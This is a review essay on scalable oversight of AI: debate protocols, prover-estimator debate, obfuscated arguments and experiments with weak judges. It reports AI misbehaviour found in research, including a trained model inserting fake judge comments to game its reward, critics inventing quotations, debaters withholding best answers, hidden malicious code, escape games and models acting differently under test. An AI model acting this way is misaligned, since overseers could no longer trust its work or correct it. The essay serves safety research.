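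*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so someone has to judge every passage. But expert readers are expensive, and training the AI requires verdicts on many contracts. The aim is to reach the same verdict as a full reading while asking experts about only a few passages.

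### Why interactive proofs fail with an oracle

In the sum-check protocol, the verifier can evaluate a polynomial at a random point such as (5, 7, 3) only because arithmetization supplies a formula. We have no such formula for human judgment. Suppose a ward manager decides whether Monday night's rota is fair. Let a be 1 if Ana works and 0 if not, and define b the same way for Ben. Let f(a, b) be 1 if the manager thinks the rota is fair and 0 if not. She can judge each of the four possible rotas, but she can't evaluate f(5, 7) because it doesn't correspond to any rota.

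The verifier could instead use the simplest polynomial that agrees with her four answers. Its value at (5, 7) is

24 f(0, 0) − 30 f(1, 0) − 28 f(0, 1) + 35 f(1, 1)

This depends on all four answers, so the verifier would have to ask her for all of them. For the hospital's full rota, with its 2,700 yes-or-no choices, the verifier would need 2²⁷⁰⁰ answers. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier would have no quick way to check it.

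In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it still holds when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle, or black box. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that IP = PSPACE fails, with probability 1, when the prover and verifier can consult the same random oracle. The PCP theorem also fails for computations that consult an oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

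This is best treated as a rule of thumb. It doesn't apply to questions with a formal specification, such as whether a theorem has a proof. A random oracle is also a pessimistic model of a person, because its answers to similar questions are unrelated, while people usually judge similar cases alike. But nobody has yet expressed this consistency as a formula that a verifier could use.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a broader limit in the random oracle model (ROM). For some t-step computations that can query a random oracle, no single-prover protocol can reduce the verifier's oracle queries to a vanishing fraction of t as t grows. This holds however many messages the prover and verifier exchange, and even if the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

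For example, suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. The verifier asks an expert about 100 of them. If one randomly placed clause is bad, a dishonest prover can send exactly the messages it would have sent if that clause were fine. The verifier will notice a difference only if it asks about the bad clause, and the chance of that is 1 per cent. A verifier that accepts good contracts will therefore accept this one about 99 times in 100. In sum-check, by contrast, a false claim leads to a wrong value at almost every point, so one random question usually exposes it.

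### How an opponent narrows the dispute

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. If a document has one bad clause among 10,000, an opponent that has found it can point it out, and the judge has to read only that clause.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dispute about software. One AI has written a large change to a program, and another AI reviews it.

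1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function step by step for that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks out one step, which calls a function from a shared library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the author says.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.

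The judge looks up which version is in use. This settles the dispute, though the judge may not understand how the rest of the change works.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate before a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, and their result still holds if the computation and the judge can both consult an oracle. Suppose an AI defends the result of a computation that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, uses little memory and sometimes consults a person. The defender first states what the memory contains halfway through. If the result is false, at least one half of the computation contains an error, and the challenger picks a half that does. The defender then states what the memory contains halfway through that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step. The judge carries out this step, asking the person if the step requires it.

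An honest defender wins by stating the true contents every time, and an honest challenger wins by always picking a half with an error. The dispute ends at a step that really occurs in the computation, so the judge never has to evaluate anything like f(5, 7), and the method still works with an oracle.

The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect. In one of its protocols, the defender writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the challenger names an operation whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the operation's name, its result and its two inputs. For s operations, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million operations.

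The paper then applies the same trick to the judge's own calculations and shows that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. No protocol could do much better, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach at most 2ᵏ different positions. If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, k must therefore be at least log₂ n.

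The judge only has to understand one operation. But bits are a poor measure of people's time, since a lawyer may need an afternoon to give a one-bit answer about a difficult clause. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the challenger must know which half contains an error, which no real computer could find by rerunning the computation.

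Chen and colleagues object that debate also needs two equally capable AI systems, both with proper incentives and one of them telling the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had acknowledged that their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Developers would try to create the right incentives by training the two systems against each other and rewarding the winner, much as AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. It was easy to see who had won each game, even though nobody could have told AlphaZero which moves to make.

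*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. One requirement is that training has come close to an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that this could fail if a debater holds back its best answers so that training never reinforces them.

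### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps to defend the result of a T-step computation, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

The defender writes out the whole computation in steps that people could check if they had enough time. The challenger looks for a wrong step, and the judge consults people about that step alone. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, so experts checking a contract might read only a few sentences of it. The paper also covers people who don't always give the same answer to the same question. Its main theorem for that case has a formal proof in Lean.

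The judge again has to understand only one step. The method depends mostly on the assumption that the AI can write out an argument that careful people could check from beginning to end. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every part of the code works and have an answer to every plausible objection. An AI that makes good choices for reasons it can't explain, as AlphaZero often does, could not do this. The argument can also become impossibly long. If every claim depends on ten others for 12 levels, there are a trillion claims at the bottom.

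Debaters could save a lot of work by spelling out only the parts they disagree about, as they do in the software dispute. But this allows a dishonest debater to use an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after such arguments came up in experiments. In her example, x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and the defender claims that x is itself prime. The defender divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. When the challenger picks a range, the defender divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

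A fast test can show that x is not prime, and therefore that the defender is wrong, without finding its factors. But to win, the challenger must repeatedly pick a range that contains a factor, and nobody has published a method for ordinary computers that could find one in a reasonable time. If it picks any other range, the defender's claim about that range is true and the defender wins. The defender can make its false argument with little computation and without finding the factors, while the challenger would have to solve an apparently intractable problem to refute it.

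An opponent helps the judge find the one bad clause among 10,000 only if the opponent can find it. Checking with a single prover has the same weakness.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that an honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One AI, the prover, breaks a question into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each possible answer is.

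1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. It then splits the question into a few smaller ones whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the answers to the smaller questions, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these probabilities settles the bet.
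4. The prover picks one of the smaller questions, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. When a question is simple enough, a person answers it, and this settles the last bet.

The stakes rise each round, and the estimator loses whatever the prover wins. The prover also gets a reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then treats the original claim as certainly false, while giving each smaller claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover bets that 90 per cent is too low for one of them, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The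 prover can't exploit the estimator's uncertainty about where the flaw is, because it doesn't know either.

An honest prover, who knows the true answers, can profit from a dishonest estimator. An estimator that starts with a false probability must either keep giving false ones until a person contradicts it or switch to true ones and contradict itself. Because the stakes rise, the prover gains more from either contradiction than it lost earlier.

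The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so a particular false answer may still get through. It also relies on an estimator that may need more computing power than the prover. The bound on this extra computing power grows about eightfold with each additional smaller question per split, and for ten questions it includes a factor of about a billion. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists for each prover. Its procedure for constructing one requires knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one some other way.

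### Stable and unstable arguments

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related.

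For example, if 66 of 99 studies find a drug effective, the claim that most of the studies do becomes false only if at least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, are wrong, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 find it effective, a single wrong study makes the claim false, and ρ is 50. An argument with 50 steps that all have to be correct is just as unstable.

A dishonest estimator can attack an unstable argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. In the example with 50 studies, it could say that exactly one study is wrong and that any of them might be the wrong one. Under that claim, each study has a 98 per cent chance of being right, but the conclusion is certainly false. An honest prover who knows that all 50 are right gains very little by exposing an error of 2 percentage points. The protocol can't distinguish this case from one in which a dishonest prover has hidden a flaw, so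 it rejects both.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument may make a correct answer lose but doesn't help a wrong one win. But the protocol rejects many correct arguments, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use the protocol for the rest. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments.

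This advice is reasonable, but it may exclude a lot. UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable step. For instance, a review of the hospital's rota might begin by interpreting "fair" as an equal number of night shifts for everyone. If that interpretation is wrong, all the evidence that follows is about the wrong question. The theorems assume that such steps are known to everyone, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

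The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question correctly. UK AISI warns that where no perfect answer exists, as with many policy questions, the debate could produce anything. Developers might notice this, because the prover would win less on average than an honest prover with a stable argument.

The main theorem was wrong when the paper first appeared in 2025. The original definition of stability used the probability of each smaller claim given the answers to others. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each claim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors of the paper, found and fixed the error.

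### Choosing what to check at random

The three researchers who corrected the theorem worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen to design a simpler protocol for stable arguments. The protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), uses random checks instead of bets.

1. The defender splits its claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. A rule that both sides accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, must lead from these answers to the original claim.
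2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the smaller claims. If the sensitivity, which is the same quantity as ρ, exceeds an agreed limit, the defender loses at once.
3. Otherwise the challenger picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and they repeat the process for that claim.
4. A person judges the last claim.

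In the drug example, the challenger picks one of the 66 studies that supposedly support the drug. If the defender's conclusion is false, at least 17 of those studies must be wrong or fail to support it, so the challenger has about a 1/4 chance of picking a bad one, even without knowing which ones are bad.

If the argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels and a sensitivity of 4, this is 1/64, so about 300 debates would expose a false claim with 99 per cent probability. A person would answer one question in each debate, or about 300 in total. Checking everything would take 970,299 answers if every claim rests on 99 others.

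The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. If the rule is as simple as a majority vote, a short program could act as the challenger.

The judge has to understand one narrow claim at the end. People must also be able to confirm that the rule is sensible, for example that a majority of sound studies is good evidence that a drug works. The check depends mostly on the defender being able to find an argument that is stable at every level.

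Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. In the example with three levels, any such protocol that is right 99 per cent of the time needs at least 63 human answers if the sensitivity at each level really is 4 and the questions at the bottom are all different. Doing better would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgments. Interactive proofs such as sum-check are powerful because they use the inner workings of a computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind a person's judgment.

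### Doing without the opponent

If the challenger only makes random checks, the verifier might as well make them itself. Chen and colleagues showed in July 2026 that one prover is enough for computations they call robust, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, a review that asks people a million questions would be robust if its result stayed the same even with errors in 1 per cent of the answers.

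1. The prover works through the review, writes down every question with the answer people would give, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
2. Using Joe Kilian's method for short proofs, the prover shows that it has a list that matches the fingerprint and that the review ends in "yes" with those answers.
3. The verifier picks 200 places in the list at random, and the prover reveals the questions and answers there. The verifier puts the same questions to people and rejects if any answer differs.

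If more than 1 per cent of the answers on the list are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is about 13 per cent. With 1,400 checks, it is less than one in a million. If at most 1 per cent are false, the result is correct anyway. The number of checks depends only on the share of false answers the review can tolerate, so a billion questions would need no more checks. This version relies on cryptography. A version without cryptography needs more questions when later questions in the review depend on earlier answers.

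The people who answer need to understand only a few hundred separate questions, not the review as a whole. The crucial assumption is robustness, which Chen and colleagues consider natural because people make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few wrong answers could overturn would not mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

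This doesn't help with contracts, one of their own examples, if a single bad clause can ruin the whole contract. With 10,000 clauses and one expert opinion on each, one wrong answer changes the result. With three opinions on each clause, two wrong answers out of 30,000 are enough to change it if they concern the same clause, so the tolerable fraction of errors is lower. The verifier would have to ask about every clause, as one would expect from the theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

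Chen and colleagues have another protocol that asks the oracle only one question, for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier then compares them with the oracle at a single random point. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so changing one answer changes nearly all the values. Barbara and colleagues explain that this is why their own proof fails for such oracles.

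The computation doesn't have to be robust here, but the oracle must be able to answer questions like f(5, 7). People can't answer such questions, though any database can be extended to a polynomial in the standard way. The method could therefore help check what an AI says about a large collection of documents, if the verifier has a trustworthy source for that polynomial's value at the random point.

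In both settings the verifier needs a description of the computation from the start, meaning the instructions a careful reviewer would follow, even if it couldn't follow them itself. In a debate, the defender can work out how to break up the question as it goes along. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single prover could convince a verifier that has no such description. People are in that position when they ask an AI to do something they don't know how to do.

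### Mistakes that people share

All these theorems assume that the oracle's answers are correct. A debate that works perfectly therefore gives the verdict that people's judgments would lead to, including any mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* explicitly assumes "good human input", meaning that people's answers, or a model's predictions of them, reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions that actually come up.

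Taking the majority answer from many people corrects for random mistakes. If each of 101 people has a 20 per cent chance of giving a wrong answer, independently of the others, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a billion. But if they all share a misconception, asking more people doesn't help. UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time.

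For example, suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about one has the disease and about ten healthy people also test positive, so a patient with a positive result has only around a 9 per cent chance of having the disease. Many people would wrongly say that the patient probably has it, so a debater who wanted the patient to have an unnecessary operation could steer the dispute towards this question and win.

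Even if people got 99 per cent of all questions right, it wouldn't help much, because a debater trained to win would look for the other 1 per cent.

An honest opponent can sometimes correct such a mistake. In the original form of debate, the opponent could ask the judge to imagine the 1,000 people and count the positive results, and many judges would then see the error. Prover-estimator debate doesn't allow counterarguments. The estimator only gives probabilities, and in the last round it does best by predicting what the human judge will say, even if that is wrong. UK AISI lists two possible improvements as open problems: bringing counterarguments back, and letting the estimator block questions that exploit a systematic bias.

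Fixed instructions offer some protection because they give the prover less control over the questions. A review that tolerates errors in 1 per cent of the answers also tolerates shared misconceptions if they affect no more than 1 per cent of the questions. But an AI that drafts a contract can still choose wording that people are likely to misjudge, and could do so in many clauses.

UK AISI also asks whether giving more weight to people who are more confident in their answers would help. This should work where people know which questions they find hard, but in the medical test example, many people would be confident and wrong.

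Some mistakes cannot be exposed by any argument available at the time. In 1880, a panel of leading physicists would probably have ruled that the aether existed, whichever of these protocols they had used.

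## How well weak judges do in experiments

The debate theorems assume that judges answer well enough and that training gives the AI systems the intended strategies. Experiments can test both assumptions. In most of these experiments, a weaker AI model stands in for a person and a stronger one for a superhuman AI. Experimenters almost always use questions with known answers, because otherwise they couldn't tell when a judge was wrong.

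### Proving answers to a fixed program

The most reliable kind of judge is a short program that someone has proved to be sound. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and proves to such a program that the answer is correct. The paper tests the idea on greatest common divisors. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. The model can prove this by supplying two extra numbers, 3 and −1, because 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The program needs only a little arithmetic to check the proof.

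Amit and colleagues trained a very small language model, with 6.7 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. When they trained it only to answer, it was right 99.8 per cent of the time but gave no proofs. When they trained it on records of successful exchanges with the verifier, it proved its answer for 60.3 per cent of inputs. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the records raised this to 96.7 per cent. This last model gave the right answer 98.6 per cent of the time, so it was right but couldn't prove it for about 2 per cent of inputs.

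The verifier's soundness doesn't depend on which model it checks, so it holds for a superhuman prover too. The success rates are less informative, because an ordinary computer can find greatest common divisors quickly without help, and the training relied on records of successful proofs, which people would not have for a problem that only an AI could solve. Amit and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't need such records and instead trains the model on its own attempts to convince the verifier.

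### Verifiers that learn what to ask

For many tasks nobody knows how to write a sound verifier, so Hammond and Adam-Day trained models to act as verifiers. In their main experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a program did what a plain-English description asked for, and it could question one or two copies of the stronger GPT-4o. Half of the programs were correct solutions written by people, and the rest contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters.

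The best protocols raised accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained to work alone, but that verifier was a weak baseline. Its original training kept only examples that it had judged correctly, which reinforced its tendency to reject too many programs. It became much more accurate when Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answers. Some of the apparent benefit of questioning may therefore have come from poor training of the baseline.

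They also counted the programs that a verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. This number matters for safety because a hostile prover would look for such cases. It was lower under most protocols than with the verifier alone, and the improved training reduced it further, but not to zero. A learned verifier has no proof of soundness, so nobody knows what a more capable prover would find.

A smaller experiment used the problem of deciding whether two networks of about ten points each have the same layout. Questioning a prover helped most when the verifier was too limited to solve the problem alone but could still learn which questions to ask.

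### Solutions that people can follow

Training a model only to get answers right can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked out each answer in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

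The researchers then tried to keep the solutions legible by training the model against a much smaller verifier.

1. They train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They train the large model in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing.
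3. They add the new solutions to the training material and start again with a fresh verifier.

The sneaky solutions became subtle. In one example, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would do.

To see whether people benefited, the researchers had 75 people judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions as that model's training went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, and it solved substantially more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

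The benefit carried over to people, which is encouraging because the training used only a small model as the checker. However, these people could have solved the problems themselves with more time, whereas someone facing a superhuman AI may be unable to follow the argument at all. The training also needed problems with known answers.

The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool either, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that different settings would have fixed these failures. If the lower limit is real, people may one day be too weak compared with the AI for this method to work.

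*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes dividing the work between two models. A solver only has to get the answer right, and a translator rewrites its rough working as a clear solution with the same reasoning and answer. In principle this avoids the legibility tax, because the solver no longer has to be clear. It would not help if the solver's reasoning couldn't be put in a form the verifier could follow.

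### Debates about a hidden text

Many early debate experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could quote from the text to support their answers. Experimenters usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews experiments by Julian Michael and others in 2023 and by Akbir Khan and others in 2024, which found that debate beat consultancy when the text was hidden from the judge. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text. This suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding the relevant passage, and less by helping the judge reason.

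These results have some bearing on superhuman AI, which may also know things that its overseers don't. But a judge can easily understand a quotation from a story. The harder case is an argument that the judge can read in full but still can't assess. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, from 2024, came closer to this case by testing weaker judge models on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, debate did better than consultancy but had only a limited advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

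Consultancy can be a very easy baseline to beat. Experimenters often make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always sides with the consultant will be right only half the time. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* recalls an experiment in which the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge. The judge's accuracy still rose as the debaters became stronger, but it did not rise with stronger consultants.

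### Debates with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, and let the debaters argue for what they believed. One model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

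The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much debate improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
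| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The small gains in the second and third rows could be due to chance. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers because the critic could point to something specific, such as an input that made the program fail. This supports Christiano's view that flaws are often easy to confirm once someone points them out. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

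Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked the answers much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. After adding mathematics problems, the same researchers wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that the judge must be above a certain level of capability for debate to help.

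A superhuman critic would easily meet the first condition. The second depends on the judge, and a person can't check a criticism that takes superhuman ability to assess. Code and puzzles are also favourable cases, because a single counterexample can show that an answer is wrong.

### Human judges and prior beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on claims about ten scientific and technical topics that few of them were likely to know well. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of ordinary ones. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. No text was hidden from the participants. About half the participants began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

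Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made little difference, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. But there were only two possible answers, so people who became confused by the debate and started guessing would also have improved on 41.3 per cent. The debate group had only about 90 people, which gives a margin of error of around ten points either way, so its final score of 57.6 per cent may be no better than chance.

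Combining judgments helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants' answers and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debates to 62.5 per cent afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident people, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, which is some evidence on UK AISI's question of whether such weighting would help. Individual judgments were also more accurate when people were confident. After a debate, 61.3 per cent of all judgments were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those made with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100. However, the topics weren't chosen to make people confidently wrong, and a debater trained to win might try to do that.

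The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Several other models showed no clear change.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold true beliefs and others to hold false ones, then had them discuss the debates in panels. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Discussion improved accuracy only in the panels of different models, so using a variety of models helps more than adding copies of the same judge.

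These participants resemble someone overseeing a superhuman AI more closely than judges who receive quotations from a story do. They could not easily check the debaters' facts and had to decide which side was more plausible. Still, experts already knew the answers, and nobody had trained the debaters to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

Debaters may not need to oppose each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify. The paper reports that this improved judge accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average, and by as much as 27.5 per cent under some conditions. This approach depends even more than debate does on the systems cooperating honestly.

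### Training against a fallible judge

A judge that does well in a single test may do badly once a model trains against it. Jiaxin Wen and others found this with human evaluators. Reviewing earlier work, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that training on evaluators' approval can produce convincing answers that are factually wrong.

Kenton and colleagues then measured the effect with an AI judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, using the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

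Without a critic, the model soon learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted comments into its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

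In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers would not know when to stop training on a task without known answers.

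The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though some real errors may take longer to explain. They think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

When researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness. This differs from what Elasky and colleagues found, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win and so gave the proposer less to rebut.

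Kenton and colleagues also tested something close to debate's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned slowly. A separate test showed that the model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so knowing the truth was evidently not enough to persuade this judge.

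The experiment is directly relevant to the plan to have each generation of AI models judge the next, but it is weaker evidence about people judging a superhuman AI. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, whereas people might fail in quite different ways. The critic also had the advantage that every problem had a definite right answer, which many important questions lack.

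### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well oversight would work across larger gaps in ability. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They had many models play four games, as either the overseer or the system trying to escape oversight, and compared the results with a general rating of each model's ability.

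In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In another game, one model hid a malicious function in a program and another tried to find it. Greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mainly because stronger models more often managed to write a hidden function that worked. Their working functions were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

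Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which would oversee the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps had a 95 per cent chance of success, for example, the whole chain would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. With the best number of steps for a total gap of 400 points, they estimated the following chances of success:

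- 51.7 per cent for debate
- 13.5 per cent for Mafia, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy
- 10.0 per cent for finding hidden functions
- 9.4 per cent for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer.

The figure for debate looks better than it is, because a judge picking one of two sides at random would be right half the time. All four figures fall further as the system being overseen gets stronger.

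These are calculations from fitted curves, and nobody has run such a chain. They also assume that a system becomes trustworthy once a weaker one has overseen it successfully. Some of the games are easier for the overseer than real life. The hidden functions were often obvious to people, and the debaters always opposed each other, whereas advanced systems might collude to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues took their general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the model's answer they prefer. These ratings partly reflect how much people like an answer, so they are an uncertain guide to systems whose answers people can't assess.

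## Whether an AI's safety can be checked without understanding the AI

The judges in debate experiments rule on one existing answer at a time. Someone who certifies an AI system as safe makes a claim about everything it will ever do and the effects on the world, including in situations nobody has thought of. People also have no agreed, precise definition of "safe" to test that claim against.

Tests provide weaker evidence of safety than they seem to. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and infers that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. That inference is too strong, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. Ruling out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence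 takes about three million miles without an intervention. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers might become more aggressive once they get used to autonomous cars. Tests are even less reliable for an AI that recognises them and behaves differently during them.

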